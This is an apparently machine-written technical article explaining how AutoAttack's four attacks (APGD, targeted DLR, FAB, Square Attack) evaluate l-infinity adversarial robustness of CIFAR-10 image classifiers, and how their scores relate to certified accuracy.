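# AutoAttack as the standard test of l-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10, and how its scores compare with certified accuracy

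## Robust accuracy and the two ways of bounding it

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks on image classifiers. It measures how often a classifier still gives the right answer after an attacker has slightly changed a picture's pixel values to cause a mistake. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard evaluation of a public leaderboard. The score that most papers quote is for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. That score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound, and the two bounds are often far apart.

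A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The CIFAR-10 test set holds 10,000 images in ten classes, such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues reached 95.2% with a wide network and ordinary training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

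A network with high clean accuracy can still misclassify images very close to the test images. An adversarial example is a misclassified image that differs too little from a test image for the correct label to change.

### What a radius of 8/255 permits

"So little" needs a definition, and the usual one is the l-infinity distance: the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the images within radius ε of an image x form the set

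$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{\,z\in[0,1]^{3072} : \max_i |z_i-x_i|\le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Mathematicians call this a ball, although it is shaped like a cube. The attacker may change all 3,072 values by the full allowance at once. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight grey levels up or down, and a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Older papers write the same radius as 8 or 0.031. Even an attacker who keeps to whole grey levels has up to 17 choices for each value, which allows as many as 10^3780 different images around a single photograph.

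This set is the threat model, the list of changes an attacker may make. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights. Croce and colleagues use radii at which the true class of an image should not change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this narrow threat model does not match real-world threats well, but defend it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

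Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. For n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct classes y₁ to yₙ, and with f_c for the logit of class c,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(z)=y_i \ \text{ for every } z\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An image scores 0 if even one point in the ball is misclassified. The ball includes the unaltered image, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

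### Why exact computation is out of reach

Nobody can try 10^3780 images, but a cleverer method might use the network's structure. Most of these networks consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which case applies to each unit, the whole network becomes linear and the question becomes easy. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that solvers which simply enumerate them come close to this worst case in practice.

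They also proved that the difficulty is fundamental, by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets all the clauses together. Katz and colleagues represent each clause by a small piece of network that computes

$$1-\max(0,\,1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)),$$

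where each q is 1 for true and 0 for false. The result is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 otherwise. A last unit adds up the clauses, and its value equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. So a method that could always decide quickly whether a ReLU network can produce a given output would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no such method is known. Their theorem covers linear conditions on inputs and outputs in general; according to Croce and colleagues, exact robust accuracy on balls of this kind is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) even for single-layer networks.

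NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some networks can still be evaluated exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an exact result at radius 0.1 for a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with adversarial examples found for 4.38% of the samples and all the others proved robust. As Croce and colleagues point out, exact methods do not scale to large enough models, which is why CIFAR-10 papers report bounds.

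### An attack bounds from above, a proof from below

An asymmetry in the 3-SAT argument explains both bounds. Running the network once on a misclassified image from the ball is enough to confirm that such an image exists, whereas showing that none exists requires evidence that covers the entire ball.

An attack searches for a misclassified version of an image. If it finds one, the image is not robust, but if it fails, one may still exist. AutoAttack accuracy is the share of test images for which none of the four attacks finds a misclassified version. This share includes every robust image plus any non-robust images the attacks missed, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

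A verifier works from the other side. It computes limits that the logits cannot leave anywhere in the ball, and if the correct class stays ahead throughout, the image is robust. To keep the computation affordable most verifiers use limits that are wider than necessary, so they miss some images that are in fact robust but never pass one that is not. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, can only be too low. Together:

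$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{AutoAttack accuracy}.$$

All three figures describe the same 10,000 images. Carlini and colleagues stress that even a proof about a specific set of examples establishes nothing about any other image.

To see how to read off the bounds, suppose a laboratory runs both AutoAttack and a verifier on one network and sorts the test set as follows.

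| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 1,200 |
| Correct at first, but an attack succeeds | 3,700 |
| Correct and certified | 3,000 |
| Undecided: survives the attack, no proof | 2,100 |

Clean accuracy is 88%, since the network classifies 8,800 unaltered images correctly. AutoAttack accuracy is 51%, since 5,100 images are either certified or undecided. Certified accuracy is 30%. Robust accuracy lies between 30% and 51%, and the 21-point gap is the share of undecided images. No image can fall into two rows, so one that was both certified and successfully attacked would mean a bug in the verifier or the attack code.

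Now suppose someone with unlimited computing time examines the 2,100 undecided images and finds that 150 of them do have a misclassified version within the radius. Then 4,950 images are robust and robust accuracy is 49.5%. The attack overstated it by 1.5 points, which is the attack error: the share of images that survive although a misclassified version exists. The verifier understated it by 19.5 points, which is the verifier error: the share of robust images that it failed to prove robust. The two always sum to the difference between the bounds, because

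$$\mathrm{AA}-\mathrm{CA}=\underbrace{(\mathrm{AA}-\mathrm{RA})}_{\text{attack error}}+\underbrace{(\mathrm{RA}-\mathrm{CA})}_{\text{verifier error}},$$

with AA for AutoAttack accuracy and CA for certified accuracy. But if the examination had turned up 1,500 weak images instead of 150, robust accuracy would be 36%, the attack error 15 points and the verifier error 6. The laboratory's table would look exactly the same. A wide interval alone does not show which of the two tools is at fault.

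In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack achieves. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, this is the attack error. They also contrast it with the error in ordinary testing, where the loss on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss and can be too high or too low by chance. An attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, and using more test images does not correct this.

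### PGD, adversarial training and gradient masking

The basic attack in this field is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse; the usual choice is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. PGD starts at the image or at a random point in its ball and repeats

$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y))\big).$$

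The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. Proj then clips any value that has left the ball back to its edge. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead solve, approximately,

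$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)}L(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

PGD handles the inner maximum by altering the images at each training step, and the network then learns from the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, training used seven PGD steps of two grey levels each, within a radius of eight. The trained network classified 87.3% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

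These figures all describe one network, whose robust accuracy is a single fixed number of at most 45.8%. Although the exact number is unknown, FGSM must have overstated it by at least 10.3 points, the gap between its result and that of the best attack in the comparison. The comparison does not show how much twenty-step PGD overstated it. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the error was small. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. They granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

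PGD depends entirely on the gradient, and a network can have a useless gradient without being robust, which is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein describe a simple case. Multiplying all the logits of a network by a large constant doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network's decisions and robust accuracy stay the same. But the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD leaves the input unchanged. The resulting increase in measured accuracy is entirely attack error.

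### Defences that did not last

Many early defences turned out to rely on this effect. A warning came in 2016, when *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced attacks that defeated defensive distillation, a training procedure proposed as a general-purpose defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

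Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. This function is a staircase, so it has no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged but computed the gradient as though the staircase were a smooth ramp. At radius 0.031, accuracy fell from the claimed 50% to 0%. A version with adversarial training fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because it was trained against a weak attack. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues also brought PixelDefend below 10%, using an attack that estimates the slope from the network's outputs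 at randomly displaced inputs instead of computing gradients.

In hindsight the original papers sometimes contained the clue. The designers of thermometer encoding had reported that adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while their own attack, with full access, left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should not do worse. Athalye and colleagues drew up five warning signs of this sort:

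- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not raise the success rate.

They cautioned that the five signs might not catch every case. Researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of all five as sufficient evidence that a defence did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticised this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because some gradient masking shows none of the signs.

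Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proposed defences had quickly been shown to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. To raise the standard, they published a long checklist, which includes checking whether doubling the number of iterations still helps the attack and whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the changes to the input are large. The checklist centres on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues also warned that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item.

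Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Yet they circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they took from three leading conferences. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers chose this because it destroys the gradient. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques, which the original evaluations had not applied methodically.

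Readers of a new paper therefore couldn't tell whether a high robust accuracy reflected a good defence or an inexpert attack until someone spent days building a better attack. Croce and Hein saw that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation, and blamed the lack of a protocol that works without tuning for each new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The two positions are compatible, because Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for any new defence.

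## How the four attacks in AutoAttack work

Anyone who evaluates a network with PGD has to choose a step size and a loss, and decide whether one kind of attack is enough. Croce and Hein blame poor evaluations on all three choices, and AutoAttack makes all three in advance. It runs an improved version of PGD, first on the cross-entropy and then on a new loss. It then runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's decision, and finally Square Attack, which pastes random patches of colour onto the image and uses no gradients.

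### Auto-PGD

The best step size for PGD varies between networks. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy against one CIFAR-10 network, a step of a tenth of the radius left an accuracy of 17.0%, and a step of twice the radius left 4.4%. On another network the ranking was reversed, with 1.9% for the small step and 9.7% for the large one. Extra iterations do not make up for a bad step size. With a fixed step, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, except at very small step sizes, which did no better in the end.

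Auto-PGD, or APGD, begins with long steps that can cross the whole ball and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Each iteration starts with an ordinary PGD step of size α_t to a trial point u:

$$u^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y))\big).$$

It then goes three quarters of the way to the trial point and adds a quarter of the previous move:

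$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^{(t)}+0.75\,(u^{(t+1)}-x^{(t)})+0.25\,(x^{(t)}-x^{(t-1)})\big).$$

The quarter carried over from the previous move is called momentum, and the weight of 0.75 determines its size. The first step has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step.

The initial step size is 2ε, or 16 grey levels at a radius of 8/255. This is the full width of the ball, so wherever a pixel value starts, the trial step takes it to one end of its permitted range unless its gradient is zero. For example, a value that was 120 in the original image may lie between 112 and 128. If the last iteration moved it from 124 to 120 and the gradient now points upwards, the trial step gives 136, which Proj clips to 128. The new value is 120 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) = 125. Plain PGD with the same step would have jumped to 128 and kept jumping from one end to the other whenever the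 gradient changed sign.

APGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size is the same as at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The condition on the highest loss detects an attack that is cycling, which the 75% test alone would miss. For example, an attack that keeps repeating three small gains and one large drop would pass the 75% test without ever raising the highest loss.

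Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also goes back to the point with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps search a smaller region, so it makes sense to start from the best point found.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations N. The first is at the start, and checkpoint j after it falls at iteration (d₁ + … + d_j)N, rounded up, where d_j is the length of the j-th interval as a share of the budget. The first interval has d₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

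$$d_{j+1}=\max(d_j-0.03,\ 0.06).$$

Each interval is 3% of the budget shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. AutoAttack uses N = 100, so the intervals last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10 and 7 iterations, followed by two at the minimum of 6. The checkpoints are therefore at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At iteration 22, the initial step size stays the same only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. In an interval of six steps, at least five must raise it. A halving at iteration 99 comes too late to affect anything, so at most seven halvings are useful, and together they can reduce the step from 16 grey levels to an eighth of one.

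Croce and Hein compared APGD, with budgets between 25 and 1,000 iterations, to PGD with momentum, which had 1,000 iterations and one of seven fixed step sizes. They attacked four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, two from Mądry and colleagues and two trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. APGD reached the highest loss on all four. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first and ended higher, because its step-size schedule depends on the budget and it took long steps for longer.

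### Why the cross-entropy can fail

A good step size is no help if the gradient is zero, as it can be when the logits are very large. To see why, write p_i for the probability that the network assigns to class i, which is e^{f_i} divided by the sum of e^{f_j} over all classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy, −log p_y, is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x f_i.$$

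An attacker who follows this gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others. But the weights p_i of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so when the network is almost certain of the correct class, every weight in the formula is close to zero.

In exact arithmetic small weights would not stop PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Networks usually run in single precision, however, which rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero and cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻⁹ from 1. Take an image with logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is correct, and scale the network's logits up by 10 and by 100:

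| Logits | Weight of the correct class | Weight of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | −0.138 | 0.117 |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | −2 × 10⁻⁹, computed as 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| (500, 300, 100, 0) | about −10⁻⁸⁷, computed as 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, computed as 0 |

At a factor of 10, the gradient no longer includes the direction that lowers the correct logit, but it still includes the one that raises the runner-up. At a factor of 100, the whole gradient is zero, so PGD cannot update the input.

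This happens with real defences. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy at radius 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely lowered the accuracy. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. The automatic step size does not solve this problem. On the whole test set, with the original logits, APGD on the cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the four attacks of AutoAttack together lowered it to 40.2%.

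*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), which introduced FAB, reports a more extreme case. PGD on the cross-entropy left a network by Pang and colleagues with 90.2% accuracy at radius 8/255, with either of two step sizes. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9% with a step of a tenth of the radius and 2.5% with a step of half the radius. Trying various divisors on every new network is the kind of hand-tuning that AutoAttack was meant to make unnecessary.

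### The difference of logits ratio

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. With the logits sorted so that f₍₁₎ is the largest, f₍₂₎ the next and so on,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{f_y-\max_{i\ne y}f_i}{f_{(1)}-f_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, this difference is 2 and the denominator is 5 − 1 = 4, so DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change DLR either, because the formula contains only differences between logits. Scaling the logits leaves the loss unchanged at every point in the ball, so it leaves the gradient unchanged too.

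DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. The denominator also affects the attack's direction. If the first class is correct, logits of (5, 4, 1, 0) give −1/4 = −0.25, whereas (5, 4, 3.9, 0) give −1/1.1, or about −0.91. The correct class leads by 1 in both cases, but the loss is higher when one wrong class is well above the others. Raising several wrong classes together, which does not by itself change the decision, increases the loss less.

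This form of the loss is untargeted: it rewards any misclassification and always follows the rival that is currently strongest. That rival may never overtake the correct class, even though another one could. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted form, with a chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{f_y-f_t}{f_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(f_{(3)}+f_{(4)})}.$$

In the example the denominator is now 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The loss is −0.44 if the target is the runner-up, −0.89 if it is the third class and −1.11 if it is the fourth. With the third class as the target, the old denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and have no gradient.

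AutoAttack runs APGD on this loss nine times, each time targeting one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Croce and Hein compared the targeted attack with an untargeted one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The targeted attack left a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 network, where the untargeted attack left an accuracy of 48.4% and the targeted one 35.9%. The targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one five, so some of the advantage may come from the extra runs. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually better.

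### APGD against PGD with fixed steps

To test the automatic step size separately from the loss, Croce and Hein ran APGD and six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, 31 of them for CIFAR-10. The six versions were PGD with and without momentum, each at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They used three losses, which were cross-entropy, untargeted DLR and the CW loss. The CW loss is the numerator of DLR, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one.

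| Loss | Networks on which APGD beat all six versions | Average accuracy left by the best single version | Average accuracy left by APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The count of wins is a demanding test because it compares APGD with whichever of the six PGD versions worked best on each network, which an evaluator could know only after trying them all. The averages in the table compare APGD with the version that worked best overall, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. APGD improves on that version by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

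The choice of loss matters more. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowers average accuracy by 5.5 points, and about half of that drop comes from two networks, those of Atzmon et al. and Pang et al., on which the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. CW is close to DLR on average but fails worse on individual networks, where it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did. It never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

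APGD did worse than PGD mainly on networks where the longest of the three fixed steps, 2ε, worked best. On one of them, PGD with that step and the cross-entropy loss left 57.3% robust accuracy, while APGD left 62.0%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that following the gradient closely is a poor strategy, and that PGD with huge steps works there as a kind of informed random search. The full AutoAttack reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 36.6%, well below both.

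### FAB: the nearest decision boundary

PGD and APGD search inside the ball for an image that raises a loss. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the misclassified image closest to the original, without using the radius ε. It succeeds if the image it finds is at most ε away from the original.

The method relies on a linear approximation. Between the correct class y and a wrong class t there is a decision boundary, the set of images where the two logits are equal. Its true shape is complicated, but near the current image x⁽ⁱ⁾ one can replace each logit by a linear function with the same value and slope. The boundary then becomes a flat surface, a hyperplane, made up of the images z that satisfy

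$$f_t(x^{(i)})-f_y(x^{(i)})+\big\langle \nabla f_t(x^{(i)})-\nabla f_y(x^{(i)}),\ z-x^{(i)}\big\rangle=0.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The l-infinity distance from x⁽ⁱ⁾ to this hyperplane has a simple formula if we leave aside the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values:

$$d=\frac{|f_t(x^{(i)})-f_y(x^{(i)})|}{\|\nabla f_t(x^{(i)})-\nabla f_y(x^{(i)})\|_1}.$$

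The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 entries. If the correct class leads by 2 and this sum is 100, the distance is 0.02, or 5.1 grey levels. Changing every pixel value by that amount, each in the right direction, would move the image onto the hyperplane. The original version of FAB computes the distance for every wrong class and moves the image toward the nearest hyperplane.

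Repeated steps of this kind soon reach the true boundary, but they can wander away from the original image x on the way. FAB therefore computes two moves in each iteration. Let δ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the shortest move from the current image to the hyperplane, and δₓ⁽ⁱ⁾ the shortest move from the original image to the same hyperplane, both within the limits on pixel values. The next image is a weighted average of the two end points:

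$$x^{(i+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big((1-\lambda)(x^{(i)}+1.05\,\delta^{(i)})+\lambda\,(x+1.05\,\delta_x^{(i)})\big).$$

The factor 1.05 overshoots the hyperplane slightly, which helps the attack cross the real boundary. The weight λ is

$$\lambda=\min\left(\frac{\|\delta^{(i)}\|_\infty}{\|\delta^{(i)}\|_\infty+\|\delta_x^{(i)}\|_\infty},\ 0.1\right).$$

When the current image is close to the hyperplane, λ is small and the attack stays where the approximation is accurate. Further away, the pull towards the original image grows, up to a limit of 10%. Croce and Hein used these constants for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the 2019 paper.

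If the new image is misclassified, FAB records its distance and moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original. In the example, the first step covers 5.1 × 1.05, or about 5.4 grey levels. If that changes the decision, the next iteration starts 4.8 levels from the original and draws a new hyperplane there. Repeating this lets the attack find closer and closer misclassified images. After the last iteration, it tries three more points on the line between its best result and the original, in case the boundary is slightly nearer.

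FAB has no step size to choose, since the distance to the hyperplane sets the length of each step. It also avoids the scaling problem. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the distance unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the formula grow or shrink equally, and the attack never computes the exponentials that made the cross-entropy fail. On the network of Pang and colleagues, PGD had left accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any rescaling.

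An older attack, DeepFool, also steps onto linearised boundaries, but it stops at the first misclassified image. Croce and Hein compared it with FAB and PGD, each run with 100 restarts, on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five l-infinity radii each. Over the 30 cases, accuracy averaged 58.8% under DeepFool, 46.1% under PGD and 45.5% under FAB. FAB gave the lowest accuracy in 17 cases and PGD in 12. But in its worst case FAB left accuracy 17.1 points higher than the best attack did, compared with 10.7 points for PGD, and PGD was slightly ahead on average on a reduced version of ImageNet. For l-infinity changes, the evidence supports using FAB in addition to PGD rather than as a replacement.

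AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB. It fixes the target class t for a whole run and needs only one gradient per iteration, that of f_t − f_y, whereas the original version needs the gradients of all the logits. This difference matters most for datasets with many classes. The target only determines which boundary FAB approaches, and any misclassification counts as a success.

### Square Attack: random patches

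Square Attack needs only the network's logits and no information about its weights or gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. The quantity to reduce is the margin, the lead of the correct class:

$$m(z)=f_y(z)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(z).$$

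A negative margin means the network misclassifies the image. The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it raises or lowers red, green and blue by the full radius, choosing the direction at random for each colour. Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks especially sensitive to this pattern. On one ImageNet network at radius 0.05, the stripes alone were enough to make the network misclassify at least half of the images.

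Each further iteration works as follows:

1. Take the current side length h from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for an h × h square.
2. For each colour channel, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value of that colour in the square.
3. Clip the result to the ball.
4. Keep the new image if its margin is smaller than the current one, and otherwise discard it.

Writing δ for the random square, the update is

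$$x'=\mathrm{Proj}_{B_\varepsilon(x)}(x^{(i)}+\delta),\qquad x^{(i+1)}=\begin{cases}x' & \text{if } m(x')<m(x^{(i)}),\\ x^{(i)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A change of 2ε spans the whole permitted range, so a pixel value that was originally 120 becomes 128 if the sign is positive and 112 if it is negative, regardless of its value just before the change. Except for values near black or white, the attack always uses the full allowance and tries only the corners of the ball, where successful l-infinity attacks usually end.

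The squares shrink over time, like the steps of APGD. At the start, each square covers about 80% of the image, or 29 pixels a side on CIFAR-10. This share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations, which reduces the side to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4 pixels. The schedule was designed for 10,000 iterations and has two more halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000, but AutoAttack keeps it unchanged and stops after 5,000.

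Square Attack uses squares because of how convolutional networks process images. Their first layer applies small filters, typically to overlapping blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, and a filter's output can change most if the attacker alters every pixel in its block. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 blocks, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle 10 and a 2 × 18 strip none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most blocks.

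They also tested each design choice on an ordinarily trained ImageNet network. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, where a query is one run of the network on an image. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour reduced it further to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised it to 91. Every variant eventually made the network misclassify every image, so the test measured speed on a fragile network and gives little indication of how many images the attack would succeed on against a robust one.

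The main reason to include Square Attack is gradient masking. Logit squeezing, a defence that keeps the logits small, is an example. On an MNIST network defended this way, at radius 0.3, one run of PGD left 70.6% accuracy. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce this to 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%. On the CIFAR-10 version, at radius 16/255, one run of PGD left 27.0% accuracy and one run of Square Attack left 7.2%, but PGD with 100 restarts lowered it further, to 1.7%.

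### Order, budget and cost

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in a fixed order and gives each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails, so the order hardly affects the score. It does affect the running time, because the slower attacks don't run on images that the first attack has already broken.

The cost is easiest to count in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes a gradient. An APGD iteration needs one of each. A FAB iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and each FAB run ends with three more forward passes for its final search. A Square Attack query is a single forward pass. An image that survives everything therefore costs

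$$\underbrace{100\cdot 2}_{\text{APGD, cross-entropy}}+\underbrace{9\cdot 100\cdot 2}_{\text{APGD, targeted DLR}}+\underbrace{9\,(100\cdot 3+3)}_{\text{FAB, targeted}}+\underbrace{5000}_{\text{Square}}=9727$$

passes, of which 1,900 are backward passes. An image that fails to the first attack costs at most about 200.

In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, measured the real cost on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255. The results for one of their networks, a WideResNet-28-10 with adversarial training, were as follows:

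| Attack | Budget per image | Passes for a surviving image | Images still surviving | Average passes per image so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 | 71.4% | 196 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 1,800 | 67.8% | 1,440 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 2,727 | 67.8% | 3,290 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 67.8% | 6,683 |

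The measurements agree closely with the count. Square Attack should add 67.8% of 5,000 passes to the average, which is 3,390, and it added 3,393. The surviving images account for almost 99% of passes, so a robust network takes much more computation to evaluate than a weak one.

### What each attack contributes

APGD on the cross-entropy runs first because it takes little compute and removes many images before the other attacks run. Croce and Hein kept this loss, despite its known weakness, because it is widely used and gave the best results on networks with random components. They left the attack untargeted for the same reasons.

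APGD on targeted DLR is the most dependable of the four attacks. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, a network's accuracy under this attack was never more than 12 percentage points higher than under the best single attack on that network. The largest gaps for the others were 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. On every network, at least one attack worked well, although each attack failed badly on some network.

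FAB has a different goal from the other attacks, so it may break images that they miss. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 33.6% under targeted APGD, 31.2% under FAB, and 29.4% under all four attacks together. The other three attacks therefore broke some images that FAB missed, amounting to 1.8% of the test images.

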